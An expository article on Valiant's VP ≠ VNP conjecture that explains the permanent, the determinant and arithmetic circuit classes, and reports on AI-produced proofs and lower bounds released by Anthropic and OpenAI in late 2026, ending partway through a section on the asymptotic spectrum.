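# What the 2026 Proofs of VP ≠ VNP Mean for the Permanent, the Determinant and Arithmetic Circuit Lower Bounds

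## What are the permanent, the determinant and an arithmetic circuit?

The permanent and the determinant are two functions of a square matrix. Both add up the same products of matrix entries, but the determinant puts a minus sign on half of them. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large matrices, but nobody has found a fast method for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists that uses only additions and multiplications. Complexity theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as a simpler variant of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-found proof of Valiant's conjecture, valid in every number system except those where 1 + 1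 = 0.

### Two sums that differ in their signs

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the entry in row i and column j of an n×n matrix A. A permutation π of the numbers 1 to n picks one entry from each row, namely $a_{i,\pi(i)}$ from row i, and never uses a column twice. The permanent multiplies the picked entries and adds up the products over all permutations. The determinant does the same with signs:

$$\mathrm{per}(A)=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\pi(i)},\qquad \det(A)=\sum_{\pi}\mathrm{sgn}(\pi)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

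Here sgn(π) is +1 if an even number of swaps puts π back in natural order, and −1 if an odd number does.

Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, computes the determinant and the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). Three of the six permutations have a plus sign in the determinant, with products 1·5·9 = 45, 2·6·7 = 84 and 3·4·8 = 96. The other three have a minus sign, with products 3·5·7 = 105, 2·4·9 = 72 and 1·6·8 = 48. Each group sums to 225, so the determinant is 225 − 225 = 0 and the permanent is 225 + 225 = 450.

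When every entry of a matrix is 0 or 1, the rows can represent workers and the columns jobs, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

The entries can come from any field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. The characteristic of a field is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if this never happens. In characteristic 2, plus and minus coincide, so the permanent equals the determinant, as the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

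### Why the determinant is cheap

Adding up all the products is impractical for either function when n is large, because an n×n matrix has n! of them (n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n). Gaussian elimination avoids this for the determinant. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can clear all entries below the diagonal, and the determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. In the example, subtracting 4 times the first row from the second and 7 times the first from the third gives (0, −3, −6) and (0, −6, −12). Subtracting twice the new second row from the new third row leaves a row of zeros. The diagonal is now 1, −3, 0, so the determinant is 0. Elimination takes on the order of n³ operations.

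Row subtraction does not preserve the permanent. In the example, the first subtraction changes it from 450 to −222.

Elimination uses division, but Valiant's question concerns computations with only additions and multiplications. Bürgisser (2024) describes several ways to avoid this problem in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*. Volker Strassen's general method for removing divisions leaves about n⁵ operations. A method that Urbain Le Verrier found in 1840 takes about n⁴, but it must divide by n!, which is impossible in fields where n! equals 0.

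Stuart Berkowitz's algorithm of 1984 has neither problem. It computes the characteristic polynomial det(tI − A), where I is the identity matrix and t a new variable. The constant term of this polynomial is the determinant of A, up to sign. Cut off the first row and column of A:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a & R\\ C & M\end{pmatrix},$$

where a is a single entry, R a row, C a column and M an (n−1)×(n−1) matrix. Suppose the characteristic polynomial of M has coefficients $q_0=1, q_1,\dots,q_{n-1}$, starting from the highest power of t, and set $q_n=0$. Then the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial of A are

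$$p_k=q_k-a\,q_{k-1}-(RC)\,q_{k-2}-(RMC)\,q_{k-3}-\dots-(RM^{k-2}C)\,q_0 .$$

Each product $RM^jC$ is a single number. The same rule gives the coefficients for M, with another row and column removed at each step until a 1×1 matrix remains.

In the example, a = 1, R = (2, 3), C is the column (4, 7), and M has rows (5, 6) and (8, 9). The characteristic polynomial of M is t² − 14t − 3. Also, RC = 2·4 + 3·7 = 29 and RMC = 409. So $p_3$ = 0 − 1·(−3) − 29·(−14) − 409 = 3 + 406 − 409 = 0, which is again the determinant. Computing the numbers $RM^jC$ by repeatedly multiplying the row R by M takes about n³ operations, or about n⁴ over all n levels. The steps work in any field, so the determinant is in Valiant's class VP over every field.

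### Ryser's formula for the permanent

The best exact method for the permanent goes back to a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963:

$$\mathrm{per}(A)=\sum_{I}(-1)^{|I|}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j\notin I}a_{i,j}\Big),$$

where I runs over all sets of columns and |I| is the number of columns in I. For each I, delete the columns in I, add up what is left of every row, and multiply the n row sums. With no column deleted, multiplying out the row sums produces every way to pick one entry per row, including the unwanted picks that use some column twice. Such a pick necessarily misses another column, and the alternating signs cancel it.

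The example matrix has row sums 6, 15 and 24, whose product is 2,160. Deleting one column at a time and multiplying the new row sums gives 5·11·17 = 935, 4·10·16 = 640 and 3·9·15 = 405, which add up to 1,980. Deleting two columns at a time leaves single columns, whose products are 28, 80 and 162, which add up to 270. The permanent is 2,160 − 1,980 + 270 = 450.

There are $2^n$ sets of columns, so computing every term from scratch takes about $n^2 2^n$ operations. Sharing work between the terms reduces this to about $n2^n$, the figure in *An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009). This is far fewer than $n!$ but still exponential. For a 30×30 matrix, Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) gives rough figures of 810,000 operations for the determinant and 970 billion for the permanent by Ryser's formula. In the week of the two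 proofs, Aaronson still put the best known upper bound for the permanent at roughly $2^n$.

### Circuits, formulas and branching programs

Proving that no fast method exists requires a definition of a method. An arithmetic circuit starts from variables and constants of the field and builds up a polynomial through additions and multiplications. Each step may use any earlier result, and any result may be reused. The size of the circuit is the number of steps. Subtraction needs no separate operation, since one can multiply by −1 and add. The circuit must compute the intended polynomial term by term, so matching its values on matrices of 0s and 1s is not enough.

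An arithmetic formula is a circuit that uses each intermediate result at most once, so it must recompute a result each time it is used again.

An algebraic branching program is a directed graph without cycles, with a source, a sink, and a linear expression on every edge. Each path from source to sink gives the product of the expressions along it, and the program computes the sum of these products.

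The polynomial (x + y)⁴ shows how circuits, formulas and branching programs differ. A circuit needs three steps to add x and y, square the result, and square again. A formula cannot reuse a result, so x + y has to appear four times, as (x + y)(x + y)(x + y)(x + y), which takes four additions and three multiplications. A branching program can have five vertices in a row, with each of the four edges labelled x + y, so that its only path contributes (x + y)⁴. One can also replace each edge with two parallel edges, labelled x and y. There are then sixteen paths, and their products again add up to (x + y)⁴. For example, the path x, y, y, x contributes x²y².

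The gap between circuits and formulas grows with the degree. Bürgisser notes that a circuit can compute $x^d$ with only about log d multiplications, while every formula for it needs d − 1.

Branching programs lie between formulas and circuits in power. A formula can be turned into a branching program because placing two programs side by side with a common source and sink adds them, and placing them end to end multiplies them. A branching program can be turned into a circuit that works through the graph from the source and computes, at each vertex, the sum over all paths that lead there. Both translations increase the size by at most a polynomial factor.

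Branching programs matter here because they are as powerful as the determinant, up to a polynomial change in size. An m×m matrix can be read as a graph on m vertices in which $a_{i,j}$ is the weight of the edge from i to j. A permutation splits the vertices into cycles, so the determinant is a signed sum over all ways to cover the graph with disjoint cycles. To turn a branching program into a determinant, we merge its sink with its source and put a loop of weight 1 on every other vertex. Because the program had no cycles, every cover consists of one former path, now closed into a cycle, and loops on the vertices that the path misses. Flipping the sign of the original edge weights gives every cover the same sign, and swapping two columns fixes the overall sign if necessary. A program with m vertices thus becomes the determinant of a matrix of size m − 1. In the other direction, determinants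 have polynomial-size branching programs, because the division-free methods consist mostly of repeated matrix products, and a matrix product can be written as a sum over paths.

The determinantal complexity of a polynomial f is the smallest m for which f equals the determinant of an m×m matrix whose entries are affine expressions (constants plus linear terms) in the variables of f. For example, the permanent of the 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, which is also the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d), so its determinantal complexity is at most 2. Determinantal complexity is always finite, because every polynomial has a formula, which can be converted into a branching program and then into a determinant.

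### The four classes

Complexity theory studies how the number of operations needed grows with n, so it works with families of polynomials, with one polynomial $f_n$ for each n, such as the n×n determinant. The circuits for different n can be unrelated. The degree of $f_n$ may grow at most polynomially in n, which rules out polynomials like $x^{2^n}$, which a circuit can compute by squaring n times.

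- VF contains the families with polynomial-size formulas.
- VBP contains the families with polynomial-size branching programs, or equivalently with polynomial determinantal complexity.
- VP contains the families with polynomial-size circuits.
- VNP contains the families one can write as a sum of a VP polynomial over all 0-1 settings of some of its variables:

$$f_n(x)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^{m}}g_n(x,e),\qquad (g_n)\in \mathrm{VP},\ m \text{ polynomial in } n.$$

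The translations above give VF ⊆ VBP ⊆ VP, and VP ⊆ VNP holds because a sum over no variables is allowed. Bürgisser reports that experts expect both VF ⊆ VBP and VBP ⊆ VP to be strict. VF equals VBP exactly when the determinant has polynomial-size formulas, and the best general construction gives formulas of size $2^{O(\log^2 n)}$. The survey *Algebraic Complexity Classes* (2013) calls it a major open problem whether polynomial-size circuits are more powerful than polynomial-size branching programs.

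The determinant is in VBP. The permanent is in VNP, and Ryser's formula shows it almost at once. Let $e_j$ be 1 if column j stays and 0 if it goes. Then

$$\mathrm{per}(A)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \prod_{j=1}^{n}(2e_j-1)\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_j a_{i,j}.$$

The factors $2e_j-1$ supply the signs, and the expression inside the sum has a formula of size about $n^2$. All the difficulty comes from summing over $2^n$ settings. VP equals VNP exactly when polynomial-size circuits can compute every such sum.

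### Why the permanent decides the question

A polynomial f is a projection of a polynomial g if one can turn g into f by replacing each variable of g with a variable or a constant. A family is VNP-complete if it belongs to VNP and every family in VNP is a projection of it, with at most a polynomial increase in n. Valiant proved that the permanent is VNP-complete over every field of characteristic other than 2. Over these fields, every polynomial in a VNP family is therefore the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size whose entries are variables and constants.

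If the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, substituting those variables and constants into them would give polynomial-size circuits for every family in VNP, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if the classes were equal, the permanent would be in VP, since it is in VNP.

The proof of completeness also shows where the argument fails for the determinant. Valiant showed that we can assume the polynomial g in the definition of VNP has a small formula, and the graph construction above writes any small formula as a permanent just as easily as a determinant. The proof must then express the sum over the 0-1 variables as a permanent too. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into small steps and reduces it to one case, a sum over a single variable that occurs twice in the matrix, say in the first two diagonal positions. Let X be the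 matrix with 0 in both positions. Setting the variable to 0 gives per(X), and setting it to 1 gives per(X) plus the permanents of three smaller matrices, obtained from X by deleting the first row and column, the second row and column, or both pairs. The sum over the two settings therefore contains per(X) twice and each smaller permanent once.

Orzel and colleagues produce exactly this combination as a single permanent by adding three rows and columns to X. The added corner is the block

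$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\ 1&0&-1\\ -\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac32\end{pmatrix},$$

and four further 1s link it to the first two rows and columns of X. The permanent of U is 2, which accounts for the two copies of per(X). The parts of U that remain when a permutation uses the links have permanent 1 where a smaller matrix should appear, and 0 where an unwanted mixture would. So the sum costs three extra rows and columns, however large X is. For the determinant no block of fixed size can do this. Orzel and colleagues prove, in characteristic 0, that the same sum over an n×n determinant needs a determinant of size at least 2(n − 2), nearly double. Over many variables, constant additions stay polynomial and repeated doublings become exponential. The result explains why Valiant's proof fails for the determinant. It does not exclude some quite different way of writing the permanent as a small determinant,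 because it covers only constructions that remove the variables one step at a time.

The fraction 1/2 in the block is undefined in characteristic 2. There the permanent equals the determinant, so it lies in VP and cannot be used to separate VNP from VP. The Hamilton cycle polynomial replaces it. This polynomial sums the same products as the permanent, but only over permutations that form a single cycle through all n indices. Valiant showed that it is VNP-complete over every field.

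### Valiant's conjecture in its two forms

In its circuit form, Valiant's conjecture is VP ≠ VNP. Outside characteristic 2 this means that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits.

The determinant form of the conjecture is that the determinantal complexity of the n×n permanent is superpolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of n. This is equivalent to VBP ≠ VNP, because VBP consists of the families with polynomial determinantal complexity and the permanent is VNP-complete.

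The circuit form implies the determinant form because the determinant is in VP, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Suppose the n×n permanent were the determinant of an m×m matrix of affine expressions, with m polynomial in n. Computing the m² entries takes about m²n² operations, and computing the determinant with Berkowitz's algorithm takes about m⁴ more. These operations would form a polynomial-size circuit for the permanent, contradicting the circuit form.

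The same reasoning does not work in the other direction, because a circuit can reuse its results in ways that a determinant of similar size may not be able to match. Bürgisser gives the best general conversion, which turns a circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree d into a formula of size $(sd)^{O(\log d)}$, and then into a determinant only slightly larger. For a polynomial-size circuit, this bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n, which can exceed any polynomial. So if the permanent had turned out to have polynomial-size circuits, its determinantal complexity could still have been superpolynomial. Bürgisser nevertheless finds the weaker determinant form cleaner, because it compares two explicit polynomials without referring to computation.

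## What did the two proofs establish, and how strong are their bounds?

Each proof gives a lower bound on the size of every arithmetic circuit for the n×n permanent, which establishes the circuit form of Valiant's conjecture and therefore the determinant form too. Anthropic's bound is larger. Both bounds eventually outgrow every polynomial, but slowly, and they remain far below the size of the best known circuits.

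### The two theorems

The central bound in Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, is the following, as Fortnow states it in Computational Complexity. Every arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n×n matrix has size at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}.$$

OpenAI's paper, *VP and VNP are different*, gives a bound with exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Aaronson says both bounds hold over all fields of characteristic other than 2.

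The symbol Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. Written out, Anthropic's theorem is that there is a constant c > 0 such that the circuit size is at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for all large n. (All logarithms here are to base 2.) Since $n=2^{\log n}$, this is the same as

$$n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}},$$

which is the form that Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports. A polynomial has a fixed exponent. Here the exponent $c(\log n)^{1/3}$ grows and eventually passes every fixed number, so the bound is superpolynomial. The growth is slow, however. To double the exponent, one has to replace n by its eighth power. In OpenAI's bound, which is $n^{c(\log n)^{1/4}}$ with some constant c of its own, it takes the sixteenth power.

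Anthropic's theorem is slightly stronger than the conjecture because its bound holds for all large n. VP ≠ VNP alone would allow the permanent to have small circuits at rare, isolated values of n, as long as no single polynomial bounded their size for every n.

Whatever the two constants are, $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds $(\log n)^{5/4}$ by any factor one likes. For large n, Anthropic's bound therefore implies OpenAI's.

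Both papers also extend their bounds to circuits that only approximate the permanent. Such a circuit may contain a parameter ε, and its output only has to approach the permanent as ε goes to 0. Approximation can be cheaper than exact computation. For example, over the complex numbers x²y is not a combination of two cubes of linear expressions, but it is a limit of such combinations:

$$\frac{(x+\varepsilon y)^3-x^3}{3\varepsilon}=x^2y+\varepsilon xy^2+\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2y^3\;\longrightarrow\;x^2y .$$

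Every exact circuit is also an approximating circuit that does not use ε, so a lower bound for approximating circuits is stronger than the same bound for exact circuits.

### The papers and their Lean proofs

According to the Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), Anthropic's paper appeared on GitHub at 5:43 a.m. Beijing time on November 24 (still November 23 in the United States). OpenAI's followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later. OpenAI dates its result to November 6 in its update log and leaves the question of priority to mathematicians.

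Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author. An internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof, and Anthropic researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's 30-page paper attributes the work to an unnamed internal model.

Both companies also released proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic's Lean proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, and a second checking program confirms it. OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines.

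Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, which may cover less than the paper does. OpenAI's formal statement covers circuits that compute the permanent exactly, as 新智元 reports, while the extension to circuits that approximate the permanent is proved only in the paper. AI readers compared Anthropic's formal statement with the theorem in its paper, since no program can decide whether a formal definition of "circuit" captures the intended idea.

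### Characteristic 2

The permanent equals the determinant in characteristic 2, so no superpolynomial bound for the permanent can hold there. Anthropic's title still mentions every field because the paper also proves the bound for the Hamilton cycle polynomial in every characteristic.

The Hamilton cycle polynomial of a 3×3 matrix has just two products, $a_{1,2}a_{2,3}a_{3,1}$ and $a_{1,3}a_{2,1}a_{3,2}$, because only two of the six permutations of 1, 2 and 3 form a single cycle. For the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), these products are 84 and 96, so the polynomial equals 180, while the permanent is 450. All permutations that form a single cycle through n indices have the same parity, so inserting the determinant's signs would at most flip the sign of the whole sum. The polynomial is hard because of the restriction to single cycles, which is still meaningful in fields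 of characteristic 2, where 1 = −1.

Outside characteristic 2, the bound for the Hamilton cycle polynomial follows from the bound for the permanent. The Hamilton cycle polynomial is VNP-complete, so the n×n permanent is a projection of the m×m Hamilton cycle polynomial for some m at most about $n^a$, where a is a constant. Then log m is at most about a·log n, so replacing n with m changes only the constant c. The same reasoning gives a bound of the form $2^{\Omega((\log m)^{4/3})}$ for every VNP-complete family, at least at the sizes m that the projections use. This derivation doesn't work in characteristic 2, because the permanent is easy to compute there.

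### The earlier bound of Strassen and Baur

For decades, the standard lower bounds for general circuits were Volker Strassen's from 1973 and Walter Baur and Strassen's from 1983. According to 新智元, nobody in more than forty years had proved a bound for the permanent of higher order than n² log n. This is only a factor of log n more than n², the number of matrix entries a circuit must read.

Strassen's method counts the solutions of a system of equations. Suppose a circuit computes the powers $x_1^d,\dots,x_N^d$ of N variables using s multiplications. Introduce a new variable for the result of each multiplication, with an equation that sets it equal to the product of the two factors. This gives s equations of degree 2. Now add N linear equations that set every output equal to 1. Over the complex numbers, each $x_i$ can be any of the d solutions of $x^d=1$, so the system has $d^N$ solutions.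 By Bézout's theorem, a system with finitely many solutions has no more of them than the product of the degrees of its equations, which is $2^s$. Hence $2^s\ge d^N$, or

$$s\ \ge\ N\log d .$$

The method needs many outputs, but the permanent has only one. Baur and Strassen solved this problem by showing that one can extend a circuit for a polynomial f to compute all its partial derivatives as well, increasing its size by only a constant factor. The construction applies the chain rule step by step from the output back to the inputs. For example, the partial derivatives of $f=x_1^{d+1}+\dots+x_N^{d+1}$ are the powers $x_i^d$, up to a constant factor, so f alone needs on the order of N log d multiplications.

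This kind of counting cannot prove a lower bound for the permanent above the order of n² log n. A polynomial of degree d in N variables has N partial derivatives of degree at most d − 1. If we set them equal to constants, Bézout's theorem allows at most $(d-1)^N$ isolated solutions, so the resulting lower bound is at most of order N log d. The permanent has N = n² variables and degree d = n, which gives n² log n.

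In August 2026 OpenAI released a further lower bound for permanent circuits. That bound must also have been polynomial, since a superpolynomial one would already have proved Valiant's conjecture. In November the bound therefore rose from a low-degree polynomial to a superpolynomial function. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur, a complexity theorist at Cambridge, judged that this advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

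### How fast the new bounds grow

Neither theorem gives a numerical bound for any particular n, because the constant c is unspecified. To illustrate how the bounds compare, we can assume c = 1 in both, though nothing in the theorems justifies this value.

Anthropic's bound is then $n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}$. At n = 256, log n is 8 and its cube root is 2, so the bound is n² = 65,536. It reaches n³ at n = 2²⁷, or about 134 million. OpenAI's bound reaches n² at n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and n³ only at n = 2⁸¹, or about 2.4·10²⁴.

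| n | $n^2\log n$ | OpenAI's bound, if c = 1 | Anthropic's bound, if c = 1 | $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^8=256$ | $2^{19}$ | $2^{13.5}$ | $2^{16}$ | $2^{256}$ |
| $2^{16}=65{,}536$ | $2^{36}$ | $2^{32}$ | $2^{40.3}$ | $2^{65{,}536}$ |
| $2^{27}\approx 1.3\cdot 10^{8}$ | $2^{58.8}$ | $2^{61.5}$ | $2^{81}$ | $2^{134{,}217{,}728}$ |
| $2^{81}\approx 2.4\cdot 10^{24}$ | $2^{168.3}$ | $2^{243}$ | $2^{350.5}$ | $2^{2^{81}}$ |

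On this assumption, n² log n exceeds Anthropic's bound up to about n = 4,450 and OpenAI's up to about n = 10 million.

A smaller c makes these crossing points much larger. Anthropic's bound passes $n^k$ when log n exceeds $(k/c)^3$, and OpenAI's does when log n exceeds $(k/c)^4$. With c = 1/2, Anthropic's bound would reach n² at n = 2⁶⁴ instead of 2⁸, and OpenAI's would reach it at n = 2²⁵⁶.

The theorems concern how the number of steps grows with matrix size, and have little bearing on the matrices people use in practice. Even with c = 1, Anthropic's lower bound for a 1,000×1,000 permanent is below 3 million steps, while Gaussian elimination takes hundreds of millions of steps to compute a determinant of that size.

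### The best known circuits

The last column of the table stands for Ryser's formula. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth asked whether fewer than 2ⁿ operations are enough to compute the permanent of a general real n × n matrix. Curticapean (2026), working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, answered the question in the same month as the two lower bounds. *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* shows that (2 − ε)ⁿ operations suffice for ε = 10⁻⁴⁰, up to a polynomial factor. The method works over every commutative ring.

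It starts from an identity of Jacques Binet and Henryk Minc that writes the permanent as a sum over all ways to split the rows of the matrix into groups. The term for each split is a product with one factor per group. For a group of b rows, the factor is $(-1)^{b-1}(b-1)!$ times the sum, over all columns, of the product of the group's entries in that column.

For the same matrix, with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), putting each row in its own group gives the product of the row sums, 6·15·24 = 2,160. If rows 1 and 2 form a group, their sum is 1·4 + 2·5 + 3·6 = 32, and multiplying by the sum of row 3 gives 32·24 = 768. The other two pairs give 750 and 732, and we subtract all three terms. A single group of three rows has the sum 1·4·7 + 2·5·8 + 3·6·9 = 270, which we multiply by 2. The total is 2,160 − 2,250 + 540 = 450.

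The number of ways to split n rows into groups grows faster than any exponential $c^n$, so evaluating each term separately would take far too many operations. Instead, one can build the groups one at a time and store intermediate results for each set of rows already used. There are 2ⁿ such sets, which reduces the number of operations to roughly that of Ryser's formula.

Curticapean reduces the number of possible sets of used rows by requiring each new group to begin with the first unused row. If no group has more than r rows, then s used rows belong to at least s/r groups, so they must include the first s/r rows. This leaves at most $2^{n-s/r}$ possible sets of size s, and the total number of sets falls below $c_r^n$ for some $c_r<2$.

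The algorithm postpones groups with more than r rows until the end, and until then records only how many rows it has assigned to each column. These records take extra storage, but each postponed row is again the first unused one, which reduces the number of possible sets. Curticapean combines 280 values of r to keep this tradeoff favorable for every way of splitting the rows.

The saving is small. A Lean proof that accompanies the paper certifies a branching program over the integers of size $2^{0.999994n}$, up to a polynomial factor. This constant is better than the main theorem's, but even ignoring the polynomial factor, the size falls to half of 2ⁿ only when n reaches about 167,000. The upper bound remains exponential, and the true circuit size of the permanent could lie almost anywhere between it and Anthropic's lower bound.

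### Quasi-polynomial size remains possible

Both new lower bounds are themselves quasi-polynomial, meaning at most $2^{(\log n)^k}$ for some fixed k, since 4/3 and 5/4 are fixed exponents. They are therefore compatible with quasi-polynomial circuits for the permanent. For example, neither bound excludes circuits of size

$$n^{\log n}=2^{(\log n)^2}.$$

For n = 1,024, this would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴. Anthropic's lower bound with c = 1 is about 2²¹·⁵ for the same n.

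VQP is the class of polynomial families with polynomially bounded degree and quasi-polynomial-size circuits. Bürgisser's extended form of Valiant's hypothesis is that VNP is not contained in VQP. Outside characteristic 2, this is equivalent to the permanent having no quasi-polynomial-size circuits, again because the permanent is VNP-complete. Any family in VNP is a projection of permanents of size at most about $n^a$ for some constant $a$, so if the permanent had circuits of size $2^{(\log n)^k}$, the family would have circuits of size about $2^{(a\log n)^k}$, which is still quasi-polynomial.

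The extended hypothesis also has a determinant form, which, unlike that of the original conjecture, is equivalent to the circuit form. The permanent has quasi-polynomial-size circuits if and only if it is the determinant of a quasi-polynomial-size matrix of affine expressions. In one direction, the general conversion from circuits to determinants turns a circuit of size $2^{(\log n)^k}$ for the permanent into a determinant of size $2^{O((\log n)^{k+1})}$. This is still quasi-polynomial, but the same conversion does not guarantee polynomial size when the circuit has polynomial size. In the other direction, Berkowitz's algorithm gives a quasi-polynomial-size circuit for a determinant of quasi-polynomial size.

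Proving the extended hypothesis would take a lower bound that exceeds $2^{(\log n)^k}$ for every k, so raising the exponent from 4/3 to any fixed number would not be enough. As of early December 2026, 4/3 appears to be the best published exponent.

There is little evidence that quasi-polynomial circuits exist, since the best known circuits only just improve on 2ⁿ. But one reason to expect exponential size has become weaker. Curticapean mentions recent subexponential-time algorithms that count the solutions of logical formulas whose clauses contain three variables each. Through a standard reduction, they also count the perfect matchings of a graph with v vertices and e edges in time $2^{o(v+e)}$, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than v + e.

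The permanent of an n × n 0-1 matrix counts the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph with one edge for each 1 in the matrix. If the number of 1s is at most proportional to n, the permanent can therefore be computed in $2^{o(n)}$ time. For a dense matrix, which has on the order of n² ones, the reduction does not improve on known methods. Curticapean leaves open whether a more efficient reduction exists. These algorithms also compute numbers from 0-1 inputs, so they do not directly yield arithmetic circuits for the permanent as a polynomial.

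### The determinant for comparison

The corresponding question for the determinant now has a far more precise answer, which depends on how many operations it takes to multiply two n×n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that about $n^\omega$ operations suffice, up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent. On November 24, 2026, one day after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI released a proof that ω = 9/4 over every field.

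*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the upper bound dates from October and that several researchers have since re-proved or extended it. The November paper added the lower bound. For every n ≥ 2, a circuit that multiplies two n×n matrices needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The Lean version proves that the exponent is 9/4 for circuits without division.

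A classical result is that the determinant has the same exponent as matrix multiplication, provided that circuits may use division. One direction turns fast multiplication into fast determinants. Cut the matrix into four blocks of half the size and use

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}P&Q\\R&S\end{pmatrix}=\det(P)\cdot\det\!\left(S-RP^{-1}Q\right).$$

A similar formula reduces the inverse of P to inverses and products of smaller blocks. Each halving adds a constant number of matrix multiplications of the smaller size, and the total number of arithmetic operations is of the same order as for one full-size multiplication.

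The other direction uses Baur and Strassen's theorem on derivatives. The partial derivatives of the determinant are, up to sign, the determinants of the smaller matrices that remain after deleting one row and one column. Divided by the determinant itself, they are the entries of the inverse matrix. Now let A and B be n×n matrices and consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}I&A&0\\0&I&B\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}I&-A&AB\\0&I&-B\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}.$$

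The matrix on the left has determinant 1, so no division is needed, and the product AB appears among the partial derivatives. A circuit for the 3n×3n determinant can therefore be turned into a circuit for multiplying n×n matrices with only a constant-factor increase in size, so the determinant needs on the order of $n^{9/4}$ operations.

This lower bound also holds for the arithmetic circuits in Valiant's conjecture, which do not divide. The matching upper bound does not automatically hold for them, because Strassen's method for removing divisions enlarges the circuit by a factor that grows with the degree, which is 2 for matrix multiplication but n for the determinant. The result that the determinant's exponent is exactly 9/4 therefore applies only to circuits with division.

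The block matrix also works for the permanent. If we differentiate the permanent with respect to the entries in the lower left block and then substitute the block matrix, we again get the entries of AB, because all the relevant products have a plus sign. The permanent therefore also needs on the order of $n^{9/4}$ operations, which grows faster than n² log n, the most that Strassen's counting method can prove. The bounds from the day before grow faster still. With c = 1, Anthropic's bound passes $n^{9/4}$ at about n = 2,700 and OpenAI's bound at about n = 52 million.

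## How do the proofs work, and how do they avoid the known barriers?

Anthropic's proof divides the problem into two cases, according to Lance Fortnow's summary on Computational Complexity. It does so with a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory that Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to study fast matrix multiplication. The proof then settles one case with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization. It uses essentially no algebraic geometry.

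Aaronson's first impression, the day after the two papers were released, was that their techniques were similar. Both seemed to him to carry out a difficult "compression" or "shortening" and finish with a diagonalization. Other accounts emphasize the differences more. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ in some key steps, and 新智元 describes two separate routes, but neither names a step that differs. Fortnow discusses only Anthropic's paper, so these accounts do not show whether OpenAI's proof also uses a spectrum and a rank argument. They also do not explain where the exponents 4/3 and 5/4 in the two bounds come from.

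Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred works, as 新智元 notes, including some by Strassen and by Ran Raz, who is known for rank-based lower bounds. The oldest is a 1918 paper by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan, and one of the newest is an OpenAI manuscript.

Fuller explanations may take a while. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thinks it might take years to understand the recent AI proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, predicted in October that people would write readable versions of such proofs, but slowly. AI may shorten the wait. When Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another AI result from this autumn, Claude produced one.

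### The asymptotic spectrum

The asymptotic spectrum helps answer questions about large powers of an object. Claude Shannon posed one in 1956. Suppose a channel transmits the letters 0 to 4, arranged in a circle, and the receiver may confuse neighboring letters, including 4 and 0. To avoid all confusion, a sender can use only two letters, for example 0 and 2. These form four words of length two, but the sender can do better with the five words 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Any two of these words have, in at least one position, letters that the receiver cannot confuse. This gives the sender √5 ≈ 2.24 choices per letter instead of 2.

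László Lovász proved in 1979 that longer words do no better. He found a function ϑ that assigns a number to every channel and has the following properties:

- If channel H can do everything that channel G can, then ϑ(G) ≤ ϑ(H).
- If the sender may choose between two channels, their values add up.
- If the sender uses two channels together, their values multiply.
- A channel with r letters and no confusion has the value r.

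For the circle of five letters, ϑ is √5. If there are M safe words of length k, then k uses of the channel can do everything that a channel with M letters and no confusion can, so M ≤ (√5)ᵏ.

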